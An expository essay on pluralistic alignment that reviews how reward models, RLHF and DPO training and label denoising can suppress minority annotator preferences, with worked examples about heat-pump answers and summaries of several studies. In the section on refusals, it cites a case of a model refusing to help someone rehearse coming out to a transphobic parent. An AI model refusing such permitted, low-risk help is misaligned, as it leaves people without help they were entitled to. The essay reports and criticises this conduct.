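When the same real annotators keep choosing short answers, their choices are evidence of a stable minority preference. "Minority" here means only that fewer people hold this preference than the opposite one. The 30 people who want short answers about heat pumps may have nothing else in common.

To learn a minority group's preferences, developers need to know at least which choices came from the same person. With only anonymous totals, they can't tell a minority with consistent preferences from people who choose inconsistently.

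Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how tastes are distributed in a population. This holds under mild conditions if each person scores a response by a weighted sum of its features.

### Serving the worst-off group

An early attempt to serve groups with different tastes came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They began by showing why one reward model can't fit such groups. Suppose a minority with share η of the population chooses A with probability p₁, and everyone else chooses it with probability p₂. A reward model trained on all the votes learns the average, p = ηp₁ + (1 − η)p₂. Its error for the minority is

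p − p₁ = (1 − η)(p₂ − p₁)

In the heat pump example, the minority never chooses A, so the predicted share of 70% is wrong by 70 percentage points for them and by 30 points for the majority. The error for a group grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences differ more from those of other groups. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the trained language model must fall short of the best model for the group by at least an amount that depends on these same two factors.

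Their method first fits several reward models:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the assignments settle.

The method requires data on which choices came from the same annotator, but not the annotator's identity. It then trains one language model for all the groups. At each step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies.

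Suppose the detailed answer A is worth 1 to the 70 people who want detail and 0 to the other 30, while the short answer B is worth 0 to the 70 and 1 to the 30. Ignoring the penalty, the best model under this objective, which leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible, produces A and B equally often, whatever the sizes of the groups. If a medium-length answer C is also available and worth 0.6 to everyone, the best model always produces C. Compared with always producing A, each member of the minority gains 0.6, each member of the majority loses 0.4, and the average falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

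The first experiment avoided this conflict. GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to write film reviews from data in which 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with one reward model made the reviews positive but left them long, while the new method made them both positive and short. The majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment, so a short positive review suited everyone, whereas no single response can satisfy people who disagree about length itself.

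The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated annotators from three pairs of groups. When the groups in one pair were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

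The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences.

| Group | One reward model, sizes 10 to 1 | One reward model, equal sizes | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2, majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Pair 2, minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
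| Pair 3, majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Compared with training on the 10-to-1 data, the minorities gained 10 to 15 points and the majorities lost nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ratios of 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, and the best single-model result for a majority was only about 1 point above MaxMin-RLHF. But they describe fitting the two reward models to groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the minorities' gains shrink to between 2 and 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, too few to measure differences of a few points reliably, so it doesn't establish that the majority loses almost nothing when a model serves a minority.

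### Choosing the groups

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated two groups of users and set the method to find two. After four rounds, it had assigned every simulated user to the right group. Real annotators may not form such clear clusters. If the method uses too few groups, people with different minority tastes share a reward model that averages their preferences. If it uses too many, a few odd choices can form a separate group, and the objective treats a group of three people the same as a group of three thousand.

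Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same reward model, so adding 5 to every score in one group's model could change which group counts as worst off without changing any prediction. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale, and they can't determine from the votes which one is right.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method that learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator personal weights on them, rather than using separate groups. The initial training needs labels tied to annotators, but Freedman cites earlier work in which about ten comparisons were enough to fit the weights for a new person.

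Personal reward models don't settle which response to give when people disagree. Freedman has a jury of these models rank several candidate responses and picks a winner by a voting rule. The choice of rule can change the result, but developers can at least inspect and replace the rule. So far, the evidence is a proof of concept with simulated annotators from different centuries.

### Keeping the pairs that a general model contradicts

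Some datasets record annotators' countries, so developers can train a reward model for each country without having to discover groups. The difficulty is that most of a country's preferences resemble everyone else's. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, try to isolate the distinctive ones. They first score each pair with a general reward model, trained on broad preference data. They then keep the pairs for which that model gives the annotator's choice a probability below a threshold τ:

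P(recorded winner beats recorded loser) < τ

With τ = 0.5, the method keeps exactly the pairs whose labels contradict the general model. It then reduces the weight of the strongest contradictions:

weight = min(1, e^((r(w) − r(l))/β))

Here r(w) and r(l) are the general model's scores for the winner and the loser, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. Suppose the general model has learned the heat pump vote and scores A 0.85 above B. It gives a record in which B won a probability of 0.3, so the method keeps the record, and with β = 1 its weight is 0.43. If the gap were 3, the weight would be 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that the more strongly a label contradicts the general model, the more likely it is to be an error.

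The method was tested on PRISM ratings by annotators from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The table shows average accuracy for OpenAssistant, the smaller of the two reward models. "Contradicting pairs" are the test pairs where the annotator disagreed with the general model.

| Training | All test pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
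| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights, τ = 0.5 | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned (τ = 0.7) | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone pushed overall accuracy below chance, because a model trained only on contradicting pairs learns to contradict the general model everywhere, including where the country agrees with it. Adding the weights fixed this. With τ = 0.5, the combined method gained 13 points on the contradicting pairs and slightly improved the overall average. The tuned version did best overall, but its threshold of 0.7 also lets in pairs on which the general model mildly agrees with the annotator, and it improved little on the contradicting pairs.

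The choice of pairs mattered. With the same weighting, the filtered selection scored 63.7%, while a random selection of the same size scored 60.3%.

Filtering kept about half of the data with OpenAssistant and a third with the larger Tülu 3 model. Oh and colleagues describe this as 170% to 280% data efficiency. These percentages appear to be the inverse of the share of data kept (keeping 58.45% gives 171%). They don't mean that the model learned as much from the smaller dataset. With Tülu 3, the filtered and weighted version scored 61.4%, or 61.8% after tuning, while training on all the pairs scored 62.9%.

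A common denoising rule would delete the pairs that this method keeps. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) check labels with a reward model and treat a pair as suspect if the recorded loser scores higher. Only 70% to 80% of the labels in four widely used open datasets passed. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) describes a similar procedure for models that handle images and text, which reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with a reward model's scores, then keeps only the pairs whose labels match the scores. With τ = 0.5, Oh and colleagues' filter applies the same test but keeps the pairs that fail it.

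Neither rule identifies why a label contradicts the model. One pair that Oh and colleagues kept came from a Canadian who asked about starting to learn Japanese at an advanced age. The winning response encouraged the user. The losing one began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", which reads like a continuation of the question. The general model scored the losing response 6.25 points higher, so the contradiction looks like the model's mistake rather than a Canadian preference. One of the most extreme responses in PRISM was an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ended in stray computer code.

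There is also evidence that many labels contradicted by reward models are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reversed labels that a pair of reward models contradicted, and people who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals. This supports correcting labels in general-purpose data. But if the checkers share the majority's taste, they will reject a minority's choice as readily as a mistake. Asking the original annotators, or others from the same group, would be a better test.

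### Tastes that no response expresses

Even a perfect record of who chose what can't reveal a preference that none of the candidate responses express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. In a more serious example, a grieving user wants a response that affirms their faith. If every candidate is secular, the user has to choose a secular one, and the record doesn't show that they wanted something else.

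To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four responses. For most prompts, the researchers prepared one response for each end of one of two value scales and a third that was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

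People's choices varied widely within every country but were close to balanced on average. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had average scores within the range the models covered. The main analysis left out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer, which may make the mismatch look larger than it is.

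Developers usually sample candidate responses independently, so unusual responses rarely appear. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four samples have only a 15% chance of including one, and it would take 23 samples to raise that chance to 60%. In the study, sets of four independently sampled responses included a traditional one 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

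Zhang and colleagues address this with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They implemented it by prompting a single model to write four responses representing diverse values. The averages rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival ones, although the prompt named neither. The models could therefore write such responses but seldom did so by default.

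The researchers then tested whether the new candidates made these tastes easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge choose responses according to one value at a time, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled candidates beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated candidates from a single model won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

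The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the candidates limited what the models could learn, but not that real users would prefer the new answers. The experiment also trained each model on one value consistently, whereas a real person's choices would be more mixed.

Zhang and colleagues used the sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. Researchers can therefore measure how people disagree on one prompt and track one person's preferences across many. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

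A losing response can teach a model only about the ways it differs from the winner, because what the two share largely cancels when training subtracts one from the other. The heat pump answers A and B differ in length, so votes between them can show whether annotators prefer brevity. But if both answers assume that the reader owns a house, the votes can't show that tenants need different advice. Recruiting more tenants as annotators would help only if some of the candidate answers were written for tenants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that pairwise comparisons can't capture preferences that nobody thought to prompt.

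Even with negatively correlated sampling, a preference pair can only show preferences about the ways its two responses differ. A model asked for responses that reflect diverse values may produce a secular and a religious response of the same length, and an annotator's choice between them won't show whether the annotator prefers shorter responses. Developers have to guess which differences matter, or ask annotators what both responses lack.

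### Variation within groups

Some groups have few annotators or none. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict how the people of a country would answer a survey question, without training on any survey answers. The method uses public statistics to combine attributes such as age, gender and religion into demographic groups, then writes a persona for each group. It generates several perspectives within each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. Averaging these predictions gives an estimate for the group, and averaging the group estimates gives one for the country.

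The new method predicted survey results more accurately than an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, both on 28,763 combinations of country and question and on a subset about health and the environment. The distance between the predicted and actual shares was 8.4% to 26.4% lower. Fine-tuning on actual survey answers can still work better. With one of the four language models tested, it gave a distance of 0.217, compared with 0.292 for the new method.

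One objection to demographic methods is that people in the same group often disagree. Wu and colleagues address this by generating several perspectives within each group. When they generated only one, the mismatch with real subgroups rose from 0.267 to 0.381.

The heat pump example shows how grouping annotators can hide a minority preference completely. Suppose a third of the annotators are over 65, and 40% of them want short answers, compared with 25% of younger annotators. Age predicts preference, and the overall share who want short answers is still 30%. But most people in both groups want detail, so a model that follows each group's majority gives everyone the detailed answer. A model that gave short answers to everyone over 65 would disappoint 60% of them.

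How well demographics explain annotators' judgments depends on the subject. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently explained some of the polarization in judgments of toxic language. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that demographic attributes don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, and that a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. A preference for short explanations seems more likely to be personal than demographic, though none of these sources tested this.

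Oh and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with countries, since a national reward model can obscure minorities within a country. Their data were also in English, which leaves out many people in Chile, Mexico and Israel. Wu and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce stereotypes and that its filter for implausible groups may exclude real ones. They say the method should not replace surveys or consultation with the people concerned.

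Developers can also combine simulated and human labels. AI simulators predict some people's choices less accurately than others', so *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing whose comparisons should get a limited number of human labels. Developers can give priority to a chosen group and to people whom the existing labels represent poorly. With these priorities and human labels for 20% of the comparisons, the models closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on people's true labels.

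## When treating the loser as noise erases legitimate users

A developer who trusts the majority can clean the heat pump data by discounting or deleting the 30 votes for the short answer. If those votes were slips, the data improve. If they came from people who want short answers, the cleaning removes the evidence that such people exist. Critics argue that majority-based training often does this to legitimate users, meaning people whose wishes a model ought to take into account. Put together from several lines of research, the argument has five premises:

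1. Many losing votes record lasting preferences.
2. The usual data don't show which ones do.
3. Denoising settles the question by agreement with the majority, or with a model trained on the majority's choices.
4. Optimization then enlarges the majority's share of the model's answers.
5. The people affected have a legitimate claim to be served.

### Many losing votes record lasting preferences

*Diverging Preferences* found that annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions for 11% to 15% of pairs, a disagreement that is hard to explain by slips alone. Research on hate speech adds another kind of evidence, because the annotators marked the words they based their decisions on.

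*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified the label. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), no annotator chose "normal", so they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

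Annotators who chose different labels often highlighted many of the same words, whereas we would expect them to highlight different words if careless reading had caused these splits. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words that both annotators highlighted, divided by the number that at least one highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least one half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for these pairs and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that chance could explain.

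This makes careless reading a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that the annotators would choose the same labels again. Someone who misunderstood the definition of hate speech, or clicked the wrong label, could still have highlighted the relevant words. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a 2–1 split could come from one misreading. They also studied labels for single posts rather than choices between two responses, and they offer the link to reward models only as a hypothesis.

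One objection is that some disagreement does not correspond to any group of people. *Are we chasing ghosts?* examined every possible group of three or more annotators for each comment in two datasets on toxic and hateful language. For some comments, every such group was split. If nobody shares the minority's view, treating it as noise may not erase any group of users.

These datasets had only five or six annotators per comment, and the researchers suspect that the relevant groups were missing. They estimate that 20 annotators per comment are usually enough for a reliable analysis. In two other datasets, with at least 70 annotators per comment, they always found a group that agreed, but three people out of 70 can easily agree by chance. A lasting preference, such as the taste for short answers, also doesn't need to come from a recognizable group.

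A vote also may not reflect the annotator's own preference. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes insecurely employed workers who give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. This weakens the evidence from any single vote, but because the pressure discourages dissent, some of the 70 votes for the detailed answer could have come from people who preferred the short one.

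### The usual data don't show which votes those are

Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes can't separate steady preferences from slips or indifference. But a developer can still read the responses. If an answer claims that heat pumps burn gas, the developer can see that it is wrong without repeated votes. This works for every pair that a fact can settle, but not for differences in length, tone or format between two sound answers.

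If the data can't show whether the 30 votes are slips or lasting preferences, critics can't say that denoising erased anyone. This objection is fair, and it limits their argument to the claim that denoising risks erasing legitimate users.

How a developer should handle the risk depends on how much harm each mistake does. Keeping 30 slips lowers A's recorded share from 100% to 70%, and A still wins. Deleting 30 lasting preferences leaves no sign that anyone wants B. Keeping the votes is also easier to reverse, because the developer can discount them later.

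### Denoising follows the majority

Zhu and colleagues sort current noise-resistant versions of DPO into smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Filtering and reweighting require deciding which records to distrust, usually by checking whether a record contradicts a trained model. Researchers mostly present this as correcting errors, but one team also set out to suppress real differences in taste.

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied text-to-image models. They call a record a minority sample if its label departs from the consensus, and they attribute such labels to annotators' errors or to "valid but niche preferences" that reflect culture or personal taste. Their method, Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO, reduces the weight of both kinds of sample.

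One of their examples resembles the heat pump vote. They asked 25 people to compare two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left picture and seven the right, but the dataset records the right one as the winner. The researchers present this as a difference in taste, but it is also the kind of record their method should discount.

The method identifies minority samples without any information about the annotators:

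1. During training, it keeps the current model and running averages of earlier versions.
2. For each pair, it measures how strongly these versions contradict the recorded label, c, and how much their scores vary, s.
3. It multiplies the two to get u = s × c, and gives the pair a weight of 1/(1 + k·u).

With k = 10, the setting for the smaller of two models, a pair with u = 0.1 keeps half its weight and a pair with u = 0.5 keeps a sixth. Another term encourages wider score gaps on pairs with a low u. The researchers reason that a model learns the most common patterns first, so a label that versions of the model contradict probably departs from the majority. They call c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but both measures compare versions of one model, not people. Because u is a product, a pair whose label every version contradicts to the same degree keeps its full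 weight, so the method may preserve some minority preferences.

There are good reasons to discount such records. Some favour pictures that are badly drawn or ignore the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels at random, the smaller model's score on ImageReward, an automated rater of pictures, fell from 0.16 to 0.00, which cancelled about half of DPO's gain. The table shows the results on the original labels.

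| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Imitating the winners | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Robust DPO | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Adaptive DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The gain over ordinary DPO was large for the smaller model and modest for the larger one, where robust DPO did nearly as well. The researchers also report fewer misplaced limbs and deformed hands in sample pictures, an improvement almost anyone would welcome.

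But all the scores come from automated raters trained on many people's judgments, so they mostly measure how well a picture fits common taste. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people like the seven in their example received pictures they liked less. Reversing labels at random can't test this either, because random reversals don't reflect any consistent taste. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority samples differ from their simulated ones.

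They consider text a simpler case, in which people judge by criteria such as length or accuracy and noisy labels are mainly errors. This is plausible for accuracy, but for length it conflicts with evidence that annotators disagree about chatbot responses most often because of length and detail.

A general-purpose model needs a default that suits most people, which justifies giving A to a user the developer knows nothing about. But it doesn't justify discarding the evidence for B, which the developer would need to serve other users differently. Denoising also doesn't have to follow the majority. Oh and colleagues compare labels with a general model too, but they keep the labels it contradicts because they regard the rest as generic.

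Majority labels can also remove evidence of disagreement from the training data. In the HateXplain study, a classifier trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong about posts on the border between offensive and hateful, compared with 0.50 for a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. Part of this difference arises because averaging outputs that disagree lowers confidence. The second classifier was also less accurate on disputed posts, at 54.5% compared with 57.9%, so recording each annotator's choice did not by itself solve the problem.

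### Optimization enlarges the majority's share

Even if the data keep all 100 votes, training can almost eliminate the short answer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse, where a model virtually ignores minority preferences even though its reward model represents them correctly.

The cause lies in the formula for the best model under the usual objective. For two responses, it becomes

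odds of A in the trained model = odds of A in the reference model × (odds of A in the vote)^(1/β)

This is why, if the reference model produces A and B equally often, the trained model keeps the 70/30 split at β = 1 but favors A by about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A for several vote splits, under the same assumption.

| A's share of the vote | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
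|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Without any penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best model always gives A, even after a vote of 51 to 49.

Optimization doesn't always favour the majority, though. If the reference model gives B nine times as often as A, training with β = 1 produces odds of 7 to 27, so A, the majority's answer, appears only 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe the bias as inherited from the reference model. When they sampled two responses to each prompt, the reference model often gave one of them nearly all the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. But that probability is for one particular text. A model can assign a very low probability to any one long answer and still produce long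 answers often, because there are so many of them.

Xiao and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about β. A reward model is rarely perfect, and dividing its scores by β can correct their scale. In the heat pump example, β = 0.1 would preserve the 70/30 split if the reward model had learned a gap of 0.085 instead of 0.85. Stopping training before the model reaches the optimum also reduces the effect.

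A more basic objection is that matching the vote serves people badly. If the model always gives A, 70 of the 100 people get the answer they prefer. If it chooses at random, giving A 70% of the time and B 30%, the expected number is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. So when the model can't tell users apart, giving A more often helps the average user. The other 30 are harmed if they never get B even when the model could find out that they want it. They can ask for a short answer, and current models will usually give one, but they have to ask every time, and people can't ask for information they don't know exists.

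Xiao and colleagues' remedy does match the vote. They replace the usual penalty with a reward for variety, −log π(y), so that the best model gives each response a probability proportional to e^(score), regardless of the reference model. On its own, this term made a small model write nonsense because it spread probability over meaningless text. A modified version applies the term only to responses to which the reference model assigns enough probability.

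With Llama-2-7B and β = 1, the modified version reduced the mismatch between the model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. People who want short answers would be unlikely to consider that an improvement, and the mismatch measure doesn't capture the problem because it only compares pairs of responses.

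A different remedy keeps groups separate during training. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response's reward with the rewards of its own preference group. A short answer written for someone who wants brevity then isn't judged by the majority's standard. This requires the developer to know which group a response is meant for.

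### The people affected have a legitimate claim

A losing vote can express several things, and they don't deserve equal weight:

| What the vote expresses | Example | What the person can reasonably expect |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Liking short answers | To get them, if this costs others little |
| Need | Depending on a grant to afford a heat pump | To learn about the grant, however few people need it |
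| Value | Putting the environment before cost | Advice that takes this priority seriously |
| Factual error | Believing that heat pumps burn gas | An accurate answer, not confirmation |
| Wish for harm | Wanting help to defraud a grant scheme | No help with the fraud |

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated preferences at all. They want AI to aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those constraints, models should adapt their language, formality and local conventions to the user. Their advice should also reflect real differences in values, such as individualism versus collectivism, if no external benchmark makes one side right and serving either side respects the constraints.

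Their reason is that people often reward what they would reject on reflection. Users say they want accuracy and honesty, but tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Some widely held values also cause serious harm. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. A model that reflected local attitudes would sometimes have to endorse violent discipline.

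Some of their evidence is not about preferences. They cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone can agree with that and still object to bribery.

The floor applies to majorities too. If 70 people prefer a confident but false answer, their number doesn't entitle them to it. Kazeev and Phan's position therefore supports correcting labels to match the facts, but not to match the majority's taste.

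Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that the floor itself reflects one culture. They reply that each part of it has an external benchmark, such as reality for accuracy and outcomes for competence, whereas an attitude to gender roles has none. This reply is weakest for lawfulness. Consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries, according to a 2023 count they cite, and a user there may urgently need something the law forbids. They define the rule of law as predictable rules applied equally, not as obedience to every statute, but this leaves open which statutes a model may disregard.

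The votes show what users want only if the annotators resemble them. The 30 people who chose B were paid to compare answers, and perhaps few real users share their taste, but the same doubt applies to the 70 votes for A.

Even with a perfect record of what users want, developers would not know how to satisfy everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems cannot align equally with everyone's preferences. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence rather than the final standard, and calls for a procedure that separates legitimate differences from preventable harm. The fifth premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim that users deserve consideration than as a claim that they have a right to a particular response.

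### Four cases

The argument works best for the short answer about heat pumps. Both answers are accurate, nobody else is harmed if a user gets B, and *Diverging Preferences* gives reason to think that preferences about length are common. If the 30 people would choose B again, their votes are not noise, and deleting those votes makes it harder to serve the people who cast them.

A losing response should not be treated as a valid alternative when its calculation is wrong. Suppose a home needs 12,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, and its heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. The detailed answer correctly gives the pump's electricity use as 4,000 kilowatt-hours. The short answer multiplies instead of dividing and gives 36,000. People who chose the short answer may want brevity, but the wrong figure helps none of them. The developer should mark that answer as incorrect,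 write a short one with the right figure, and keep the evidence that some people like brevity.

A refusal is harder to judge when people disagree about it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how AI should behave. About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will do. Of those who did, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed views. One respondent objected that a model had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

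If 70 annotators prefer such a refusal and 30 prefer that the model help, neither group has made a mistake. The person asking also has far more at stake than annotators who merely find the subject uncomfortable, so the argument is right that the majority's vote shouldn't settle the matter here. But if the request is for instructions that could injure other people, a refusal that depends on the user's preferences would protect nobody, because anyone who wanted the instructions could claim to prefer fewer limits. Such requests need one shared rule, even though some people will dislike it.

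Votes have a different weakness when few people need the information. Suppose B adds a paragraph about a grant for low-income households, and most annotators find it irrelevant. As with the Pell Grant, the votes measure how many people prefer each answer but not how much the choice matters to them. So even an accurate 95/5 split with no denoising could lead to the wrong default. The argument's conclusion holds here, but noise correction is only part of the cause.

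### When to denoise, personalize, ask or decide collectively

Saravanan and colleagues' rule for choosing between denoising, personalizing and asking for more information uses only what annotators' answers reveal, so it can't account for facts or harm to other people. Under this rule, someone's steady belief that heat pumps burn gas would be grounds for personalization. Before applying the rule, a developer should therefore check whether a fact decides between the responses and whether giving people what they prefer would seriously harm others.

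| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A fact shows that one response is wrong | Denoise: correct the label, even against the majority |
| One person's choice could seriously harm others | Decide collectively on a shared rule |
| Neither applies, and annotators' choices vary mostly by chance | Denoise: estimate the common preference |
| People steadily differ, and the model knows what the user prefers | Personalize |
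| People or situations differ, and the model doesn't know which applies | Ask the user if the answer is worth the effort; otherwise use a default |

Estimating how steady choices are takes many answers. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure of choosing correctly for one pair, and the true values are at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee then requires about 3,800 repeated comparisons and 15,000 single votes. This is a worst-case bound, and their simulations needed far fewer. Still, the size of the bound is a reason to make such decisions for broad types of prompt instead of individual pairs.

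Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, worked out when asking the user a question is worth the effort. In their model, a task involves n yes-or-no preferences, and users belong to one of two groups with opposite preferences. Each question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess by the AI.

In the simplest version, where everyone follows their group exactly, one answer reveals all the rest. If the AI doesn't ask, it guesses what the majority wants and gets all n preferences wrong for the minority. If the minority's share is m, the average number of wrong guesses is m × n, so asking pays when

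m × n > 1

With a 30% minority, asking a question is worthwhile if at least four preferences depend on the answer. With a 5% minority, more than 20 must depend on it. Below these thresholds, a model that maximizes the average benefit never asks, and the minority always gets the wrong result. Even with a 30% minority, asking only about length in a single conversation isn't worthwhile, because the expected benefit is 0.3 and the burden of asking is 1. But if the model remembers the answer, one question can be worthwhile over four conversations.

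The formula weights every preference equally. If missing the heat pump grant is w times as bad for an eligible user as answering a question about income, asking is worthwhile when m × w > 1. For a 5% minority, w has to exceed 20, which is easy to imagine for a grant worth thousands of dollars. A model could also avoid the question by mentioning the grant in one sentence.

Giving more weight to the worst-served users changes how many questions to ask each user. Park and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating the burden of answering one question as equal to 0.3 wrong guesses. Four questions gave the highest average benefit. The best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality, and to all ten with a still stronger one. In their theoretical model, however, an extreme aversion to inequality could reduce the best number to zero, because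 some users' preferences remain unpredictable however many questions they answer, so more questions only add to their burden.

A model can also offer a compromise instead of asking a question. Park and colleagues show that, if inequality between groups matters, the best response may combine features that each group wants. An answer about heat pumps could begin with two sentences for the shopper and continue with the details for everyone else.

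Collective decisions need evidence that preference pairs don't provide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that a comparison doesn't let annotators separate their own taste from their view of the public good. An annotator might dislike a refusal but support it as a rule for everyone, or might never make a request but want others to be free to make it. Developers therefore have to ask people, including those most affected, which rule should apply to all users. Kazeev and Phan recommend that developers publish their limits with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. Annotators' votes can't replace this process, because the annotators thought they were choosing the better of two answers.
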